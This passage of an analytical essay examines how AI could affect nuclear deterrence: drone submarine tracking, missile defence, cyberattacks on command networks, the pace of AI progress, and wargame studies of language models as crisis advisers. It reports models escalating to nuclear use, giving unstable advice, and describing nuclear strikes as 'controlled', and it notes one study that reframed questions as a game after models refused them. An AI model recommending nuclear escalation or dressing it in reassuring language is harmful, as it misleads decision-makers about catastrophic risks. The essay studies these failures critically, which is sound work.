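Stefanick expects better autonomy too, but thinks energy and communication are harder problems. He cites a Chinese study of an American drone with an improved power system, which found that it could travel 560 kilometres at 19 kilometres per hour, or about 2,780 kilometres at half that speed. The drone would run for little more than a day at the higher speed and about 12 days at the lower one. A submarine can stay submerged for months, so a drone would have to hand over its target to another drone before running out of power.

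The second drone would have to be close enough to detect the first one's signal. If drones could signal over 10 kilometres, covering 10 million square kilometres would take about 100,000 of them, plus more in transit or under repair. Doubling the range would cut the number to 25,000, but each drone would need a louder signal, which the submarine might detect. Pimpale's cheaper manufacturing could make a large fleet more affordable, but it would not change this trade-off.

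China is already building drones with much longer ranges. *China's Undersea Strategy* (Horowitz, 2026), testimony to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, reports that the largest designs are about 40 metres long and have a range of 18,500 kilometres. China was testing two of them in the South China Sea by the autumn of 2025. Drones like these weaken the argument from energy but do little to solve the communication problem. They are more than a third as long as a Chinese nuclear attack submarine, so building thousands of them would be very expensive.

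### Which submarines are most at risk

The United States tracked Soviet missile submarines during the Cold War, which is a serious reason not to rule out tracking in the future. Admiral David Jeremiah, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, later recalled that "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were". This was done without modern AI. American submarines were much quieter than the Soviet ones and could begin following them as they left port. Stefanick thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain such an advantage over Russia or China.

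The risk still differs between countries. In 2009 the US Office of Naval Intelligence judged China's missile submarines noisier than Russian attack submarines of an older design. Newer Chinese ones are probably quieter, but the public evidence is poor. A retired American naval intelligence officer told Congress in 2018 that the United States could not count on finding them in a crisis. Submarines in port are easy to see from space. In Stefanick's example, only five of about eight planned Chinese missile submarines are at sea, so the others would be exposed.

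Russia and China protect their submarines by keeping them in nearby waters, where they can use aircraft, mines and seabed sensors against forces hunting them. Stefanick argues that new underwater technology will usually help the defender more, because equipment is easier to install and maintain close to home. Drones sent to remote waters must travel farther, hide better and communicate without help from the shore.

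China's "Transparent Ocean" programme fits this argument. It would connect seabed sensors, buoys, ships, aircraft and satellites, and use an AI system called the "Deep Blue Brain" to combine their data. Horowitz considers it a growing threat to American submarines near China, but says parts of it are still in research and development, and a fully transparent ocean is unlikely because communicating underwater is difficult. The programme would threaten American attack submarines in the Taiwan Strait more than missile submarines in the open Atlantic or Pacific. It could also make China's own deterrent safer by making it harder for American submarines to hunt nearby.

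Some earlier researchers were much more worried. The Australian National Security College's *Transparent Oceans?* (2020) warned in its subtitle that the task of countering submarine detection "may be insuperable". Stefanick and Sanchez reached the opposite conclusion five or six years later. These studies were written by different people, so they do not show that anyone changed their mind. Still, the more recent work gives stronger reasons to expect survival for submarines than for launchers.

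That conclusion depends partly on how fast science advances. Stefanick looked ahead about 20 years and did not consider what would happen if AI did most undersea research. If research moved ten times faster, as Pruet and colleagues imagined, states might make 20 years of ordinary progress in two years. They would still have to build the sensors, install them at sea and keep them working while an opponent tried to interfere.

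### Missile defence

An attacker would not have to destroy every hidden weapon if its missile defences could reliably stop the missiles that survived. Interceptors can target a missile soon after launch, while its engines are burning, or later, while its warheads are coasting through space.

Warheads in space are hard to tell from decoys because there is no air to slow down light objects, so a balloon can follow the same path as a heavy warhead. Suppose 20 missiles survive a first strike and each releases one warhead and nine decoys. The defender sees 200 objects and, if it cannot tell them apart, needs at least 200 interceptors. If AI correctly identified 90 percent of the warheads and 90 percent of the decoys, the defender would fire at 18 warheads and 18 decoys. It would need only 36 interceptors, but two warheads would get through even if every interceptor hit.

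A defender's ability to tell warheads from decoys is limited by analysis, which AI could greatly improve. But the AI would have to learn from examples, and rivals have strong reasons to keep their best decoys secret. Winter-Levy also points out that rivals could mislead the defender during missile tests they expect it to watch. The defender might not find out how well its software works until a nuclear war.

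Attacking missiles before they release decoys avoids this problem but leaves less time. A long-range missile's engines burn for only a few minutes, so interceptors have to start nearby. For missiles launched from deep inside Russia or China, that means putting interceptors in orbit, as the United States plans to do for its Golden Dome missile defence system.

Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, identify how long a missile's engines burn as a key influence on how many interceptors a defender needs. Suppose, for example, that the engines burn for 180 seconds, the defender takes 40 seconds to detect the missile and respond, and an interceptor travels at 4 kilometres a second. The interceptor then has 140 seconds to reach the missile and can come from up to 560 kilometres away. If the engines burn for only 120 seconds, it has 80 seconds and can come from up to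 320 kilometres away. Each interceptor then covers about a third of the area, so the defender needs about three times as many.

AI could shorten the defender's response time. If the defender took 10 seconds instead of 40 to respond to the slower missile, each interceptor could come from 680 kilometres away, and the defender would need about a third fewer interceptors. But the opponent could more than cancel that gain by building missiles with faster-burning engines, because even a defender that responded instantly would have to get an interceptor to the missile before its engines stopped.

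Stein and colleagues estimate that a constellation would need between several thousand and tens of thousands of interceptors and cost tens to hundreds of billions of dollars to set up, depending on the missiles and interceptors. The defender would have to keep replacing interceptors as they fell out of orbit. If 10,000 interceptors lasted five years each, it would have to launch 2,000 a year to keep the same number. *24 Space-Based Missile Defense Satellites Cannot Defend Against ICBMs*, an older article from the Union of Concerned Scientists, put the number at hundreds for thin coverage of North Korea and at least a thousand for larger regions.

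These estimates imply that each interceptor would cost millions of dollars. Pimpale gives an example in which AI-assisted research could lower that to $100,000. If prices fell that far, the industrial obstacle would be much smaller. But Stein and colleagues also think Russia and China could easily develop effective countermeasures, and cheaper interceptors would not prevent that.

Winter-Levy cites work by Laura Grego, who studies missile defence, on how this competition might develop. The side launching the missiles can fire many at once, send them from unexpected directions, use missiles that manoeuvre, or attack the defences themselves. He adds that a state could deliver nuclear weapons by other means, such as Russia's nuclear-powered Poseidon torpedo, which even a perfect missile shield would not stop.

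If AI helped an attacker destroy most of its rival's launchers, the attacker's missile defences would have fewer missiles to stop. But a single surviving submarine could launch many missiles at once from a place the attacker did not expect.

### Software flaws and nuclear command

The effect of AI on NC3 is the hardest to predict. Finding software flaws mostly takes analysis, so an AI might become much better at it without new equipment, such as the ships and sensors needed to hunt submarines. Outsiders also cannot judge how many flaws remain, because states keep the details of their nuclear networks secret.

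Pimpale thinks an AI is unlikely to take over an early-warning system outright, but could find ways to confuse or delay it, or make officers less confident in it. He cites Anthropic's Mythos model as evidence that AI can discover flaws in software. Winter-Levy thinks cyberattacks are the most plausible way for AI to weaken NC3. He thinks their main use might be to delay the rival's response, giving the attacker time to destroy more weapons.

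A defending state can also use AI to find and repair flaws in its own software. An attacker may not know what software the state uses or whether it has already fixed a particular flaw. Winter-Levy considers it an open question which side AI will help more. The answer may differ between states, since some have much more money and better engineers for repairs.

Redundancy makes an attack harder even if the attacker finds a serious flaw. Suppose a launch order can travel by any of five routes, and an attack has an 80 percent chance of blocking each one. If the routes use different equipment and fail independently, the chance of blocking all five is about 33 percent. If they all depend on the same software, exploiting one flaw could block every route, raising the chance to as much as 80 percent. This is why nuclear states use separate networks, different software and some equipment that is not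 digital.

Parts of NC3 also have physical protection. According to Lalwani, some command bunkers are about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon. Flying command posts are hard to track from the ground because radar cannot detect aircraft far beyond the horizon. But the Nautilus Institute identifies NC3 as especially vulnerable to improvements in accuracy and sensing. An attacker with accurate missiles would not need AI to destroy a large radar at a known location.

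The attacker would also have to rely on a cyberattack that it had never tried on the real network. An AI might build a better simulation of that network, but the attacker could not be sure that the simulation included every backup. Keeping secret access to the network for months in preparation would give the rival more chances to discover it. A government that found an intruder in its nuclear systems might think a first strike was about to begin.

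A cyberattack that only partly worked could be just as dangerous. Officers who no longer trusted their warning screens might wait for better information, or they might decide that the failure was part of an attack. The attacker could not predict which they would do.

Even a complete loss of communications might not prevent retaliation. British missile submarines carry a sealed "letter of last resort" from the prime minister, which may tell the commander to retaliate if a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. If an attacker cut every link between London and a submarine, its commander might open the letter partly because of the silence.

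## Does the speed of AI progress change the nuclear risk?

To protect its arsenal, a state has to build decoys, retrain launcher crews and repair its software. This takes time, and the state will not start until it sees a reason to. The danger from AI may therefore depend on how quickly AI improves as well as on how capable it eventually becomes.

In 2018 Geist and Lohn thought speed made little difference. They compared more than two decades of steady progress with a sudden jump that still left AI worse than people in some respects, and called the two "largely indistinguishable" in their effect on nuclear security. Several later authors consider speed decisive.

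### Why the 2018 paper treated both paths alike

Geist and Lohn compared only the outcomes of fast and slow AI progress, and expected AI to make dangerous mistakes in both cases. A warning system that misleads an officer in 2040 is about as dangerous whether engineers took two years or twenty to develop it.

Participants in the Santa Monica workshop also assumed that weapons would change slowly. They knew AI could advance much faster, but armed forces take so long to buy equipment that they pictured future forces much like those already in development. If the missiles and satellites of 2040 will be much the same whatever happens in AI, a sudden jump in AI would change the nuclear risk less.

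But this assumption is also a reason to care about speed. New software can run on equipment a state already owns, so a jump in AI could make its existing satellites much better at finding a rival's launchers long before the rival could replace those launchers. Geist and Lohn acknowledged that the two paths might differ from the standpoint of "preventive policy", but did not develop the point.

Speed also matters if, as the workshop participants thought, the risk is greatest just after a new capability arrives. Suppose people need three years to learn a capability's limits. If a new one arrives every six years, states face an unfamiliar capability half the time. If one arrives every year, they always face about three unfamiliar ones at once.

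The effect of faster AI progress depends on the type of risk. Horowitz thinks accidents are most likely at a moderate speed, when armed forces are enthusiastic enough to deploy an algorithm that is still unreliable. They will probably wait if progress is very slow, and if it is very fast, the algorithm may become reliable before it causes many accidents. For AI that helps find a rival's weapons, he thinks slower progress is safer.

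His point about accidents assumes that militaries replace their early systems. A military that bought a flawed warning system might keep it for years, and faster progress in commercial AI would not make that system safer.

### Advantage and adaptation

Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the critical question is the relative speed of two processes. One is how quickly AI progress turns into a military advantage, and the other is how quickly the states it threatens adapt. If the advantage arrives first, it opens a window of vulnerability, which lasts until the threatened state catches up. (Geist and Lohn used the same phrase for the few minutes in which an attacker can hit a launcher it has found. Winter-Levy is describing changes from year to year.)

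Suppose the leading state needs B years to turn an advance in AI into a working military capability. Its rival needs N years to notice and another R years to respond. If all these periods start when the leader begins work, the window lasts N + R − B years, and there is no window if the result is zero or less. The numbers below are invented:

| Advance | Leader builds (B) | Rival notices (N) | Rival responds (R) | Window |
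|---|---|---|---|---|
| New missile interceptors | 5 years | 1 year | 3 years | None |
| The same interceptors, built twice as fast | 2.5 years | 1 year | 3 years | 1.5 years |
| Better software for existing satellite images | 0.5 years | 2 years | 0.5 years | 2 years |

A window can open because the leader moves quickly or because the rival is slow. American tracking of Soviet submarines during the Cold War fits the second case better. Winter-Levy cites work by Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green, who think the Soviet Union may have been slow to make its submarines quieter and change how it used them between the 1960s and the 1980s. Soviet submarines also had to pass through narrow waters, such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, to reach the open ocean. Even so, the tracking was never good enough for a disarming strike.

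That window closed without a nuclear war, which is somewhat reassuring. But only part of the Soviet arsenal was exposed. Very fast AI progress might expose launchers, submarines and command networks at about the same time, and the threatened state would have to protect all of them at once.

States can adapt some tactics almost immediately, such as by having launcher crews drive faster or hide under netting, but introducing a new kind of weapon takes much longer. In 2026, about ten years after Russia revealed its Status-6 torpedo (now called Poseidon), Horowitz still reported disagreement about whether it existed and how close Russia was to deploying it.

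Speed therefore affects how a frightened government can respond. With ten years' warning, it can build quieter submarines and more reliable communications. If it has only ten weeks, it may be limited to quick measures that make an accidental war more likely, such as letting junior officers fire its missiles. This seems a stronger reason to worry about fast progress than the chance that a leader would attempt a disarming strike.

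A window also pressures both sides because they know it will not last. The leader may want to use its advantage before the rival catches up, and a rival that expects a window may consider a preventive attack before it opens.

If AI sped up both sides equally, windows would get shorter. In the table's second case, making everything five times faster would cut the window from 18 months to less than 4. But people would still have to notice a threat, agree that it is real and decide what to do. If noticing still took a year while all the building went five times faster, the window would last about 13 months.

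Winter-Levy expects similar human delays to restrain the leading state. Even if the technology changed overnight, that state would have to test it, revise its military plans and rehearse a very complicated attack, and its leaders would have to be willing to order one. He is probably right that this would take much longer than the breakthrough itself. But slow institutions protect the rival only if the leading state's are at least as slow as the rival's. If the leading state lost two years to caution while the rival lost the same two years to complacency, the rival would be no safer than before.

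### Changes a rival can see

The table's third case produces the longest window because the rival takes longer to notice the software, even though it is the easiest of the three advances to counter.

Winter-Levy says in the interview that if a state fills the sea with sensors or builds a large missile defence, other states can watch the work and prepare. He says the United States is discussing a system that might cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years and stop North Korea's long-range missiles, but not an arsenal the size of Russia's. Nobody could build such a system in secret. But he says that if a state suddenly got much better at analysing images and signals it was already collecting, its rivals might not know that anything had changed.

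Software improved in secret can find launchers only in the data a state collects, such as satellite images, so it adds little where the state has few sensors, as in most of the deep ocean. To hit the launchers in time, the state might also have to move missiles close to its rival's borders, and the rival would see them even if it knew nothing about the software. Hidden progress could therefore help a state locate many launchers without enabling it to destroy them.

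Cyberattacks are harder to see coming. An AI might find a flaw in a rival's command network without accessing it, for example by studying a copy of its software. The rival would have nothing to detect until the attacker tried to get in.

Secrecy also makes reassurance difficult. If a government knows it couldn't detect such an advance by a rival, seeing no sign of one is little comfort. It may have to guess from what AI can do in public. After reading about a breakthrough in mathematics, for example, it may wonder what similar models have found in its rival's satellite images.

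### What experts expected and what happened

Horowitz cites a survey by Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), to show how much experts disagree about the pace of AI. In May and June 2016, 352 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences estimated when AI would reach various milestones. Their answers show what researchers expected just before the early nuclear studies.

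Together, the surveyed researchers gave a 50 percent chance that within 45 years machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Some of them were instead asked when machines could take over every occupation, and their answer was 122 years. The two questions are nearly the same, so the 77-year gap suggests the researchers had no settled forecast.

Thirty-one respondents estimated when AI would be able to "routinely and autonomously" prove theorems good enough for top mathematics journals, including choosing what to prove. Their median estimate was 43.4 years, or about 2059. Horowitz rounds this to 45 years and gives a range of about 15 to almost 85 years, so even the earliest date was about 2031.

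The researchers expected automating their own work to take even longer. The median estimate was 80 years among those who had studied in Europe, 109 in Asia and 124 in North America. This matters because arguments for a very fast takeoff usually depend on AI doing AI research. The researchers also gave a median 10 percent chance that AI would become vastly better than people at everything within two years of reaching human level.

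Opinion had barely moved by late 2019, when respondents to another survey, *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), gave human-level AI a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2060. Among a small group who had also answered the first survey, that date moved from 2062 to 2076, although the change could have been random. RAND and SIPRI therefore agreed with most specialists when they treated general AI as distant.

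Mathematics then moved much faster than the forecast. In September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Williams (2026) reports that on 20 November Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found while working with Anthropic's model Claude. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which is closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets computers check every step.

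These results do not quite meet the 2016 definition. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Alpöge guided Claude through months of repeated work, so Claude did not find the proof on its own. OpenAI's release of 377 results in October comes closer, because most took a single prompt. The milestone also requires the AI to choose its own theorems. Still, AI had solved some of the hardest problems in mathematics more than 30 years before the median date for routine journal papers.

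The researchers also misjudged the relative difficulty of different tasks. They expected a robot to fold laundry as well as a shop worker by about 2022, nearly 38 years before AI could do mathematics research. Even if the laundry robot had arrived on time, the gap would have been only about four years. Given this error, they may also struggle to predict whether AI will help first with sonar, batteries or missile guidance.

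The companies may not get much warning either. Anthropic describes an earlier attempt to settle the Riemann hypothesis in which Claude failed but unintentionally produced a different new result. Claude recommended that a human number theorist check the work. A company that cannot predict what its models will discover may not be able to tell a government when to expect a new military capability.

Forecasts still differed widely in November 2026. Earlier that year, Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, had said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. AI's progress in mathematics was a major reason.

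The researcher Ege Erdil was more cautious in a debate that Patel published later that month. He gave about a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion that produced AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. The two views still have similar implications for nuclear planning, because a government that saw a one-in-five chance of such a change within three years would have good reason to start protecting its forces immediately.

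In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan also expected AI to keep improving quickly, but argued that people and organisations would set the pace of its effects. They saw a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. That gap is a reason to doubt that progress in mathematics will carry over to everything else. AI research falls somewhere between these two kinds of task. A program can often measure whether a change improves a model, but large experiments take computing power and time, and nobody can check a research direction the way Lean checks a proof.

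A rival's forecast of AI progress affects how early it starts to adapt. In the 2016 survey, researchers with first degrees from China gave a median forecast of 28 years until machines outperform people at everything, compared with 76 years for those with first degrees from the United States. Many of the Asian respondents were by then studying or working elsewhere, so their answers are weak evidence of what the Chinese government expects. But if governments disagree as widely as these researchers did, the one that expects slow progress will probably be late to protect its weapons.

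### From a proof to a weapon

Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check the answer. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people had compiled Alpöge's code by the day after its release, and several independent programs had confirmed the proof. An AI can fail at a proof thousands of times and lose only computing time. A navy, however, has to test each new sensor at sea, in different seasons and against submarines that are trying to hide.

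The checking programs can confirm a proof that nobody understands. Torres reports that written versions of the Riemann proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. A president given an AI's list of submarine positions might also be relying on reasoning that no adviser could follow, but no program could confirm that the submarines were there. The success in mathematics might make leaders trust such a list more, even though it would lack the main reason to trust the proof, which is that programs confirmed it.

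The results show that AI can solve problems that experts had failed to solve for generations. This weakens any argument that AI cannot solve a military problem because people have worked on it for decades without success. It matters most where the obstacle is analysis, such as combining weak signals from many sensors.

The delay between an invention and its military use varies. Horowitz points out that Robert Fulton offered the British Admiralty a submarine about a century before Germany sent submarines to war in 1914. Inventors first had to produce better engines, batteries and torpedoes, and an AI that could do research might greatly shorten a delay like that. But faster research would not have sped up the adoption of better rifles in the American Civil War, because the rifles already existed and some Union generals distrusted them.

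Fear of an enemy can shorten both kinds of delay. The United States dropped two atomic bombs in August 1945, less than seven years after scientists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. A state that thought its survival was at stake might move just as quickly with AI-designed sensors or interceptors. But Pimpale thinks the United States leads China in AI by about seven months, less than a tenth of the time between the discovery of fission and the bombings. A project that took years would give China time to develop or steal similar AI and use it to protect its forces.

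The delay between an AI advance and its military use is shortest for software. An intelligence agency could test a better model on images it already had and start using it within months, without building anything a rival could photograph. AI progress in mathematics and programming is therefore a poor guide to when a state could track every submarine at sea, but a better guide to progress in image analysis and cyberattack. Those are also the areas where a rival is least likely to notice that it has fallen behind.

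## Do general models make nuclear decisions safer, and is human control enough?

A general model can affect a nuclear crisis because an officer can ask it what to do, even if it plays no part in finding submarines. Most early authors wanted people to keep the decision to launch, and they worried that faster wars would leave less time to make it. AI advice is relevant to both concerns, since it could help a leader think through the decision or replace much of the leader's own reasoning.

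### The adviser RAND expected by 2040

In 2018 Geist and Lohn thought it reasonable to expect that by 2040 AI would advise leaders on at least some escalation decisions. AlphaGo's developers were already working on StarCraft, a computer game in which players manage armies and their supplies. Geist and Lohn thought that by 2040 AI might play parts of a military wargame better than people, and that commanders would then probably trust its suggestions at least as much as a human adviser's. They worried that this trust would be unjustified, because success at games and everyday tasks is weak evidence of skill in a nuclear crisis.

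They also feared that an enemy might attack because it believed it could fool the AI adviser, for example by launching missiles in a pattern that the AI would judge harmless.

Geist and Lohn hoped that AI would eventually make fewer mistakes than people. They also described a more ambitious idea, "radical transparency", in which a government would give its rival a copy of its AI adviser. The rival could then see which actions would lead to escalation and avoid them. Geist and Lohn admitted that the rival could also use the copy to learn exactly how far it could go without provoking a response. But they thought any such system should be safe even in enemy hands, since an enemy might steal it anyway.

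Nobody could test much of this in 2018, because AlphaGo could only play Go. A language model can read a description of a crisis and recommend a response without any special training. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites a Bloomberg report that the Pentagon was testing five language models as military planners by July 2023. A crude version of the adviser existed long before 2040, and researchers could start measuring what it recommended.

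### The first crisis simulations

Rivera and colleagues had copies of one model run eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days in each run. Each day, each country chose from 27 kinds of action, ranging from peace talks to a full nuclear attack. They tested five models in three situations (a calm start, an invasion and a cyberattack), with ten runs for each combination. They scored each action for escalation, from −2 for a peaceful step to 60 for nuclear use.

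All five models escalated at first, even in the calm scenario, and none de-escalated significantly later. Nuclear attacks were rare. In the calm scenario, they made up about 0.2 percent of the actions of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and none of the actions of GPT-4 and Claude 2. For a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm, the share was about 7 percent. That training evidently made a large difference, though Rivera and colleagues present their results as illustrative and warn that the wording of their prompts probably affected the results.

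The simulations had no human players for comparison. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) had 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, play a wargame about a fictional crisis between American and Chinese ships near Taiwan. They then had three models simulate teams playing the same game. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. The number was 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. On this measure, the more capable models were less like the experts.

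The simulated teams were also poor substitutes for real ones. Their members hardly ever disagreed, and describing them as pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths" did not significantly change what they did. In another test, GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often when the briefing included a list of the president's priorities, one of which was avoiding escalation. A president who had asked for restraint would not expect this result, though it may have occurred because the list put protecting American service members first.

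Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, thought such findings had caused too much alarm. They repeated the calm scenario from Rivera and colleagues' study with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, and tried two simple changes. Lowering the model's "temperature", a setting that controls how random its answers are, reduced the average escalation score by up to 48 percent. Telling the model to think about ways to de-escalate before it acted reduced the score by 57 percent and eliminated nuclear attacks, though there had been only about six across ten games. Elbaum and Panter concluded that calls to restrict the use of language models in national security were premature.

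Elbaum and Panter's results show that users can make a model more cautious, but also that its advice changes easily. If fewer than 50 added words can more than halve escalation, a frightened official might increase it with an equally short addition. The researchers also did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so they could not tell whether the model was giving good advice or advising countries to give in.

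### Three models play at nuclear war

That distinction matters in *AI Arms and Influence*, in which Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers. The models played 21 games over 329 turns. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move and announced their intended action. They then chose an action from a ladder of 30 options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and it did not have to match the announcement. Random accidents sometimes pushed a nuclear move further up the ladder than the model had chosen.

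In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side passed the point that Payne labels tactical nuclear use. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 percent of nuclear threats and attacks. All-out nuclear war happened three times, once because Gemini chose it and twice because an accident turned a smaller nuclear move by GPT-5.2 into a larger one. No model chose any of the eight kinds of concession on the ladder.

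Two features of the design make these results look more alarming than they should. Territory decided the winner, and the side that escalated further usually gained it, so a model that made concessions would have been playing badly. The study also counts any move above a certain level as tactical nuclear use, even though some of those moves are only threats. A side that jumped straight from conventional fighting to threatening a strategic nuclear strike would count as having used nuclear weapons, so the true number of games with nuclear use may be lower than 20.

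The effect of deadlines is harder to dismiss. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was so cautious that its opponents began to ignore its threats, and it lost to both other models. In games with one, it escalated past the tactical nuclear level every time and won three-quarters of the games. The two sets of games also used different scenarios, so the deadline may not explain the whole change. But a president facing incoming missiles would have a deadline too. An official who had tested GPT-5.2 only in games without a deadline might have wrongly concluded that it was always restrained.

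### The same model with different questions

Two studies from August 2026 also included GPT-5.2. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) tested nine models as advisers to a country called Alpha in the last round of a contest with a rival that has no nuclear weapons. A nuclear launch guarantees victory, and the rival cannot retaliate. In one version, Alpha is already certain to win, so a launch would gain it nothing. Touchent presented the contest as an academic game because several models refused to answer direct questions about using nuclear weapons.

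Some models' advice depended on the language used. When Alpha was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of runs in English and in none in Japanese. Touchent then kept the prompt in English but told the model to write all its analysis in a particular language. The launch rate rose to 93 percent with English analysis and was 37 percent with Japanese analysis. The Japanese answers often mentioned moral costs and the deaths of millions, although the prompt did not. Each figure comes from only 30 runs, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance. GPT-5.2 launched nearly every time in every language.

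*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used much more ordinary questions. International relations experts wrote 151 short scenarios about escalation, arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. In the escalation scenarios, eight models chose between doing nothing, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons. Varying the countries and wording produced about 380,000 answers across all the scenarios. Every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of its answers about escalation, but the models chose nuclear threats in 8 to 22 percent.

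GPT-5.2 therefore gave very different results in the three studies:

| Study | What GPT-5.2 had to do | How often it chose nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| *AI Arms and Influence* | Play a whole crisis against another model | Passed the tactical nuclear level in 64% of games |
| Touchent | Make the last move against a rival that cannot retaliate | 100% of runs in English |
| Jensen and colleagues | Pick one of five responses to a written scenario | Under 2% of answers |

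The first figure counts games and the others count single answers, so they are not strictly comparable. The three results don't establish how likely GPT-5.2 is to recommend a nuclear attack, because that depends on whether the prompt describes a game, how the model wins, whether the enemy can retaliate and how much time is left. Newspaper reports that "AI" chooses nuclear war in some percentage of simulations leave out most of what determines the percentage.

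The models' advice also varied by country. On average, the models in Jensen and colleagues' study chose a nuclear threat or attack 31 percent of the time when they advised North Korea, compared with 10 percent for the United States. Some of this difference may be sensible, because countries have different nuclear policies. When the researchers examined a small sample of the models' explanations, a quarter of those for China mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

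### From a simulated decision to real advice

In most of these simulations, the model makes the decision. Governments say they want models only to inform people, who could reject a reckless suggestion or never ask for one. Governments would also probably use a specially prepared system with access to secret intelligence, and companies have already released newer models than those in the studies. The simulations therefore cannot show how likely a real leader is to start a nuclear war after consulting AI. They also cannot show whether AI would give worse advice than people, because most don't compare models with people, and researchers have no real nuclear war to learn from.

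These results are better evidence that the advice is unstable. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, changing the order of the answers each time. All five replies matched for only 43 percent of the escalation questions. For 24 percent, the same model chose a nuclear option in some replies and a non-nuclear one in others.

Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat 20 percent of the time when asked a certain question. If five government offices each ask once, there is a 67 percent chance that at least one will receive that recommendation. An official who already wants to make a threat could also keep asking until the model recommends one, which would take five attempts on average. The president might then hear about that recommendation but not about the earlier answers that advised against a threat. The Soviet program VRYAN similarly fed leaders' own fears back to them.

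A more consistent model would reduce this problem, but it would not necessarily give safer advice. In the same study, Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model on escalation and also chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9 percent of its answers.

The instability of a model's answers also weakens the case for radical transparency. A rival with a copy of the adviser might ask how the United States would react to a blockade and get a different answer from the one the president got. The rival would also have to guess what the president's staff had typed. In Payne's games, opponents that relied on GPT-5.2's record of restraint suffered when a deadline approached. A shared copy might still help an attacker, who could test thousands of false reports on it to find one that made an attack look harmless.

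### Would a person catch the mistake?

A human decision-maker protects against bad advice only by noticing that it is bad, and automation bias makes that less likely. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) also describes the opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice even when it is better than their own judgement. In 1988 the computer system on the USS Vincennes correctly identified an aircraft as a civilian airliner. The crew rejected its conclusion and shot the aircraft down.

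The largest experiment on this subject is Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants tried to identify a military target, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. Switching from a right answer to the algorithm's wrong one was a sign of automation bias, and keeping a wrong answer when the algorithm was correct was a sign of aversion. People with a little knowledge of AI were the most likely to trust it too much. Those with almost none were slightly averse to it, and those with the most were better calibrated.

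Kahn and colleagues later gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets were less prone to both mistakes. This is encouraging, and the researchers think military training and experience with AI may explain it. But the cadets were volunteers who typically spent about 12 minutes on a survey with no lives at stake, and an exhausted general in a nuclear crisis might behave differently. Deciding whether to escalate also may not have a right answer, as identifying a target does.

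A more capable adviser could make the problem worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people showed more automation bias with a machine that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. The numbers below are invented, but they show what this could mean for 1,000 recommendations:

| Wrong recommendations | Mistakes the reviewer catches | Mistakes that get through |
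|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 40 |
| 50 | 5 | 45 |
| 10 | 1 | 9 |

In the second row, the adviser makes half as many mistakes as in the first, but slightly more get through because the reviewer has stopped checking carefully. In the third row, the adviser makes so few mistakes that decisions are safer even though the reviewer catches almost none of them.

That might be acceptable for predicting which missile parts will fail, where a military can count the mistakes. It is more dangerous in a nuclear crisis, which may be unlike anything the adviser has handled before. Suppose the adviser is wrong 30 percent of the time in a crisis, even if it did well on routine questions. The careful reviewer from the first row, who catches 60 percent of mistakes, would let through 12 bad recommendations out of every 100 the adviser makes. The complacent reviewer from the third row, who catches 10 percent, would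 let through 27.

Unlike with older machines, an officer reviewing a language model's advice can ask it what evidence it relied on, what would change its conclusion and how another adviser might argue against it. This could make human review much better informed. In one of Payne's games, Gemini wrote that its opponent's empty threats might be hiding preparations for a strategic strike, but then predicted something milder and lost. A person who read the explanation could have noticed that the prediction did not match the warning.

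But an explanation can make a bad recommendation more persuasive. In another game, GPT-5.2 described a series of nuclear strikes as "controlled" and limited to military targets. An accident then escalated the strikes into all-out nuclear war. A tired reader might have accepted the reassuring language without asking how the enemy would tell a limited attack from the start of a larger one.

A second opinion would help only if it came from neither the same model nor another trained on similar text. The false alarm of 1979 suggests that the best check is probably a person with separate evidence, such as a radar operator who can look for the missiles an AI has reported.

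### Less time or more?

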